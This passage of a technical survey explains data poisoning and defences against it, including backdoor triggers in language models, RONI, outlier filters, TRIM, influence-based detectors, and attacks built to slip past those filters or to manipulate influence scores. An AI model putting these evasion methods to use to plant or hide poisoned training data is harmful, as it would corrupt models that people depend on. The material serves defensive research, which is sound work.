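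A few fake ratings can easily change how a recommender scores an item that hardly anyone has rated, but not how it scores a popular one. Clean examples of a feature work the same way as genuine ratings, so more data protect the feature only if they include examples of it.

An attacker who invents a trigger chooses a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text. Another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text would therefore add almost no competing examples, so the number of poisoned documents matters more than their fraction. *Train Once, Answer All* reports that its poisoned model behaved much like the clean one when the trigger was absent, which fits this explanation. Koh and Liang's attack, by contrast, targeted ordinary photographs, and each additional photograph of a dog or a fish helps the learner classify such images. Halder and colleagues measured prediction quality on clean text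 and did not study backdoors, so applying their theory to triggers is an extrapolation.

Even for overall quality, measurements at high poison rates may not predict the damage at low ones. Halder and colleagues expect the ample-data law to hold in language models only while the poisoned fraction is at least comparable to the ratio of effective features to effective examples. Below that level, the scarce-data law should apply. The damage then falls more slowly as the poison is reduced, unless extreme examples are very common ($q$ below about 1.24). An estimate for 0.0001% poison extrapolated from a model with 1% could therefore be too low.

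## How well can a learner find or withstand poisoned data?

Mei and Zhu suggested that defenders could use their attack too. A defender would compute the best attack on the training set and have someone inspect the points it changes most. In the Lake Mendota example, this would expose an attacker who changed only the value for 2000, but not one who shifted almost every year slightly. This defence therefore works only if the defender can guess what the attacker wants and which changes the attacker tries to avoid.

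They also argued that learners built to resist altered test data do not solve the poisoning problem. Such a learner might spread a spam filter's weights over many words, so that a spammer can't get a message through by leaving one out. But it still learns those weights from the training data, so false labels would make it spread them over the wrong words.

### Testing each point on trusted data

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked SpamBayes, also proposed a defence called RONI ("reject on negative impact"). The defender trains one model on a small set of trusted examples and another on the same set plus one new example, then rejects the new example if the second model does noticeably worse on held-out data. An email that contains a whole dictionary does a lot of damage by itself, so RONI has a good chance of catching it.

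RONI tests examples one at a time, so it can miss points that do harm only in combination. For example, suppose the support vector machine has $C = 1$ and a trusted set of ten examples at −1 and ten at +1. Any single mislabelled point up to 18 leaves the boundary at 0, so RONI accepts one at 10. It accepts a second point at 10 for the same reason, but adding both to the training set makes the machine label everything negative.

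Relying on a trusted set also has problems, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. With only a little, the defender may reject genuine examples that differ from it, and whether a small set is enough remains an open question. An attacker may also get correctly labelled poison past the people who check the trusted set.

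### Removing outliers and trimming

A defender without trusted data can look for unusual points and remove them before training, which is called sanitisation. Koh and colleagues studied five common filters:

- *Distance.* Remove points far from the mean of their class.
- *Slab.* Do the same, but measure distance only along the line that joins the two class means.
- *Loss.* Train on all the data and remove the points that the model fits worst.
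- *Projection.* Find the few directions in which the data mostly vary, and remove points that lie far outside them.
- *Nearest neighbours.* Remove points whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

Trimmed regression, or TRIM, repeats the loss filter many times. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Manipulating Machine Learning* for linear regression with $n$ genuine points and $\alpha n$ poisoned ones:

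1. Fit the regression to $n$ points chosen at random from the whole data set.
2. Find the $n$ points with the smallest errors under this fit.
3. Refit the regression to those points, and return to step 2 until the loss stops changing.

In the earlier example, ten genuine points have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and adding $(2, -3)$ lowers the slope $\theta$ from 1 to 0.29. The fit to all eleven points has an error of 0.71 on each genuine point and 3.57 on the poisoned one. TRIM drops the poisoned point and recovers $\theta = 1$.

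Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds however the attacker chooses the poison. If $\hat\theta$ is the best possible trimmed fit and $\theta^*$ is the model trained on clean data, then some set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ genuine points satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, L(D_{\text{clean}}, \theta^*),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $L$ is the training loss. The reason is simple. The $n$ genuine points are one possible selection, so the best selection has a loss no higher than theirs. At most $\alpha n$ of the selected points are poisoned, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are genuine, and their squared errors cannot add up to more than the total. With 20% poison, the bound is 1.25 times the clean loss. It allows the regression to fit the remaining fifth of the genuine points arbitrarily badly.

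The guarantee also applies only to the best possible trimmed fit, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. Suppose the attacker adds $(20, 0)$ instead. If the random starting set contains this point and nine genuine ones, the fit is $\theta = 0.022$. The poisoned point then has an error of 0.44 and the genuine points have errors of 0.98, so TRIM keeps the poisoned point and drops a genuine one. It finds the right answer only if the starting set leaves out the poisoned point, which has a probability of 1 in 11. The defender could restart many times and keep the fit with the lowest loss, or limit the range of $x$.

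TRIM also needs to know how many points to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports tests of TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10%. When the estimate was too low, some poison stayed in, and when it was too high, TRIM discarded genuine data. Either mistake could raise the regression's test error.

### Attackers who expect the filter

All these methods assume that poison looks unusual or fits badly. Koh and colleagues tested them against an attacker who designs poison to evade them. They trained linear support vector machines on two text data sets, the Enron spam emails and the IMDB film reviews. The attacker added 3% poisoned points (about 124 emails on Enron), and the defender then discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The filters defeated all the existing attacks tested. Koh and colleagues' own attacks, designed to pass all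 five filters, raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

The filters failed because they evaluate each point separately, while an attacker can choose points that make one another look normal. Poisoned points placed close together are not isolated, and a learner is more likely to fit a group than a single stray example. When Koh and colleagues removed this coordination from one of their attacks, the error on Enron rose no higher than 11% under the loss and projection filters.

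Filtering can also remove genuine data. A defender who discards 5% of a data set that contains about 3% poison loses at least 2% of the genuine examples, even if the filter finds every poisoned one.

The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the test data and the defence. The attacks raised the error on Enron to between 18% and 24%, or to between 11% and 19% if the attacker did not have the test data. The loss filter, unlike the other filters, prevented much of the damage if the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or stopped training after one pass through the data. The attacks did less harm to the classifiers of handwritten 1s and 7s and of dogs and fish, for which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already computed reassuring certificates.

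With a distance filter in place, stronger regularisation generally increased the error on Enron, even though it limits the effect of any one point. A heavily regularised model has trouble fitting both the genuine points and the poison, so it fits the genuine ones less well. Koh and colleagues note that Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite for image recognition, in experiments with few training points and no filter.

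Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers must test a defence against attacks designed to evade it. A filter may stop every published attack only because those attacks weren't designed to evade it. They also doubt that better outlier detectors would be enough, because an attacker can skew the averages of some data sets, such as those that follow a bell curve, with points that look realistic.

A more promising idea is to limit how much any one mistake can add to the training loss. Suppose a learner minimises the number of training errors directly, and an attacker adds three points for every hundred genuine ones. The model trained on clean data would make at most three errors on the added points per hundred genuine points. The learner would replace that model only with one that made no more errors in total, so errors on the genuine points could rise by at most three per hundred. The hinge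 loss gives no such guarantee, because a single point can have a very large loss. But minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, and smoother bounded losses can have bad local minima that an attacker could exploit.

### Poison that sits too close together

The nearest-neighbour filter removes isolated points, so it would miss the tight cluster of poison that the Beta attack produces. The distance test described earlier catches such clusters. If a defender uses both tests, the attacker has to match the density of the genuine data.

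Gulciftci and Gursoy also tried three other defences. One flags points that lie near the centre of the other class and, like the distance test, made no mistakes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. A version that uses clustering instead of a fixed distance was nearly as accurate. The third flags a point if the most common label among its closest neighbours changes when twice as many neighbours are counted. It found all the poison on MNIST, but 45% of the images it flagged were genuine. On the more varied CIFAR-100 images, 61% of those it flagged were genuine.

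Poison made up 20% of the data in these tests, which makes the detectors look more reliable than they would with less poison. The neighbour comparison wrongly flagged about 21% of the genuine MNIST images. If it flagged the same share with 1% poison, fewer than one in twenty flagged images would be poisoned. Gulciftci and Gursoy also chose each detector's settings to maximise its accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. The distance test misses poison if its threshold is too low and flags genuine images if it is too high. Gulciftci and Gursoy left attacks adapted to the detectors for future work.

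### Influence as a detector

In the example where TRIM failed, a defender could instead rank the points by *self-influence*, which is a point's estimated influence on its own loss. When the learner fits all eleven points, the poisoned point at $(20, 0)$ pulls the line towards itself, so its squared error is only a quarter of a genuine point's. But its self-influence is a hundred times as large as the genuine point's, so the defender would inspect it first.

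Koh and Liang tested self-influence on logistic regression with 4,147 training emails from the Enron data. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any false labels. Checking the emails with the largest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than starting with those with the highest loss, and much faster than checking at random. The result held across 40 random sets of flips. Ranking by self-influence also requires no clean test set. However, the experiment used random flips rather than a deliberate attack, and a poisoner can spread the influence over several points. In the regression example, four points at $(10, 0)$ move the line exactly as far as one at $(20, 0)$, but each has only about six times the self-influence of a genuine point.

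A defender who has seen the model make a suspicious mistake can trace it back to the training data. *Delta-Influence* tests this on image classifiers with three kinds of poison. Two are backdoors, one triggered by a small patch and the other by a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, makes invisible changes to correctly labelled images so that the network misclassifies a chosen test image. Plain EK-FAC influence scores did badly in these tests.

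The method therefore measures how the scores change. It gives the misclassified test image a random label and blurs it, rotates it or alters its colours, then recomputes the influence of every training image. The poisoned images trained the network to associate that test image with the attacker's label, so changing the image and its label lowers their scores. The scores of genuine images show no consistent trend. The method repeats this with several transformations and flags the training images whose scores drop sharply nearly every time.

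In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged images that are poisoned, and recall is the percentage of poisoned images that the detector flags. Poisoned images made up 1% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 0.25% for CIFAR-100, except in the patch attack on CIFAR-100, where they made up 0.7%.

| Data and attack | Plain: precision | Plain: recall | Change: precision | Change: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
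| CIFAR-10, pattern | 2.9 | 100 | 13.3 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 2.8 | 67.1 | 17.6 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100, pattern | 0.9 | 96.8 | 2.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4 | 47.2 | 2.1 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 3.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 96.9 |

Plain influence was no better than random selection at finding the images poisoned by Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. For the pattern attack, plain influence found all 500 poisoned images but also flagged nearly 17,000 genuine ones, a third of the training set. Using the change in influence reduced the false alarms to about 3,300.

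That is still a lot of genuine images to discard, but the networks still performed well without them. Once the networks were retrained without the flagged images, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, compared with three of the six when plain influence was used to flag images. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, removing the fifth of the poison that was detected stopped the attack completely, while removing the other four fifths left it working every time. Test accuracy was 91.0% after removing the flagged images and 92.2% after removing only the undetected poison, so removing genuine images flagged by mistake probably lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

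The defender needs at least one test image that the attack has affected. A known poisoned training image is a poor substitute. On CIFAR-10, a search that started from one found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, and the attack still succeeded. In another experiment, with larger photographs and 10% poison, using ten affected test images instead of one raised the precision for the patch attack from 49% to 67%. All three attacks are older than the detector, so these results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who expected it.

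### Combining influence with content checks

Another way to reduce false alarms is to read the suspicious examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) automates this for language models fine-tuned to summarise documents. The attackers replaced some of the training summaries with ones that reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact, or portrayed a social group unfairly. The defence selects the 20% of training examples with the greatest influence and runs a separate check on them for each kind of manipulation.

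When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the most influential fifth of the examples contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack. Selecting examples by influence alone would therefore give a precision of about 40%. Content checks raised the precision to between 86% and 96%, but each check was designed for an attack the defenders already knew about.

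The paper gives a recall of 84% to 94%, which is higher than the share of the poison that falls in the influential fifth. Recall could not be that high if it were measured against all the poison, so it is probably measured against only the poison among the candidates. The defence would then find about 60% to 80% of all the poison.

Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who anticipates the search and spreads the poison evenly over high, medium and low levels of influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. If recall again counts only the candidates, the search found a far smaller share of all the poison. Undoing the effect of the detected examples still removed about 89% of the malicious behaviour, down from 90.5%, perhaps because poison with little influence does little damage.

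One proposed test needs no training data, so a defender can use it with only the finished model. It makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as replacing words with synonyms, and measures how much more often the model then leaves those sentences out of its summaries. Poisoned models had average scores of at least 8.2, compared with 3.0 for clean ones, and a threshold of 7.5 separated them without false alarms. The attack that spread its poison over different levels of influence still produced a score of 8.1, above the threshold.

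### Manipulating the influence scores

Influence scores can also mislead a defender if someone has tampered with the model. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, study a dishonest party who trains the model and reports each training example's influence. The party leaves the training data unchanged and calculates the scores correctly, but from a slightly altered model. One motive is money, since a data market might pay more for influential examples.

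The preprint *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) reports results for classifiers trained on image features from a fixed network. The manipulator picked a training image at random and tried to make it the most influential in the set. This worked for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the data set, and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Giving the image more weight during training never worked. Yadav and colleagues also proved that the scores of some examples resist manipulation whatever model the manipulator trains.

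Even multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression by the same number changes the influence scores. Suppose two training examples differ only in how well the model fits them, and it classifies both correctly, with logits of magnitude 1 and 3. If the Hessian affects both equally, the first has 5.7 times the influence of the second. Halving the weights reduces this ratio to 2.1 without changing any predicted label. In experiments where a second model used influence scores to make its predictions fairer, this kind of rescaling changed a measure of fairness by up to 16%.

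An attacker who can only add or alter training data does not have this much control, so a defender who trains the model and computes the influence scores in-house is safe from this manipulation. A defender is still vulnerable to it when using influence scores to look for poison in the training data of a model they bought already trained.
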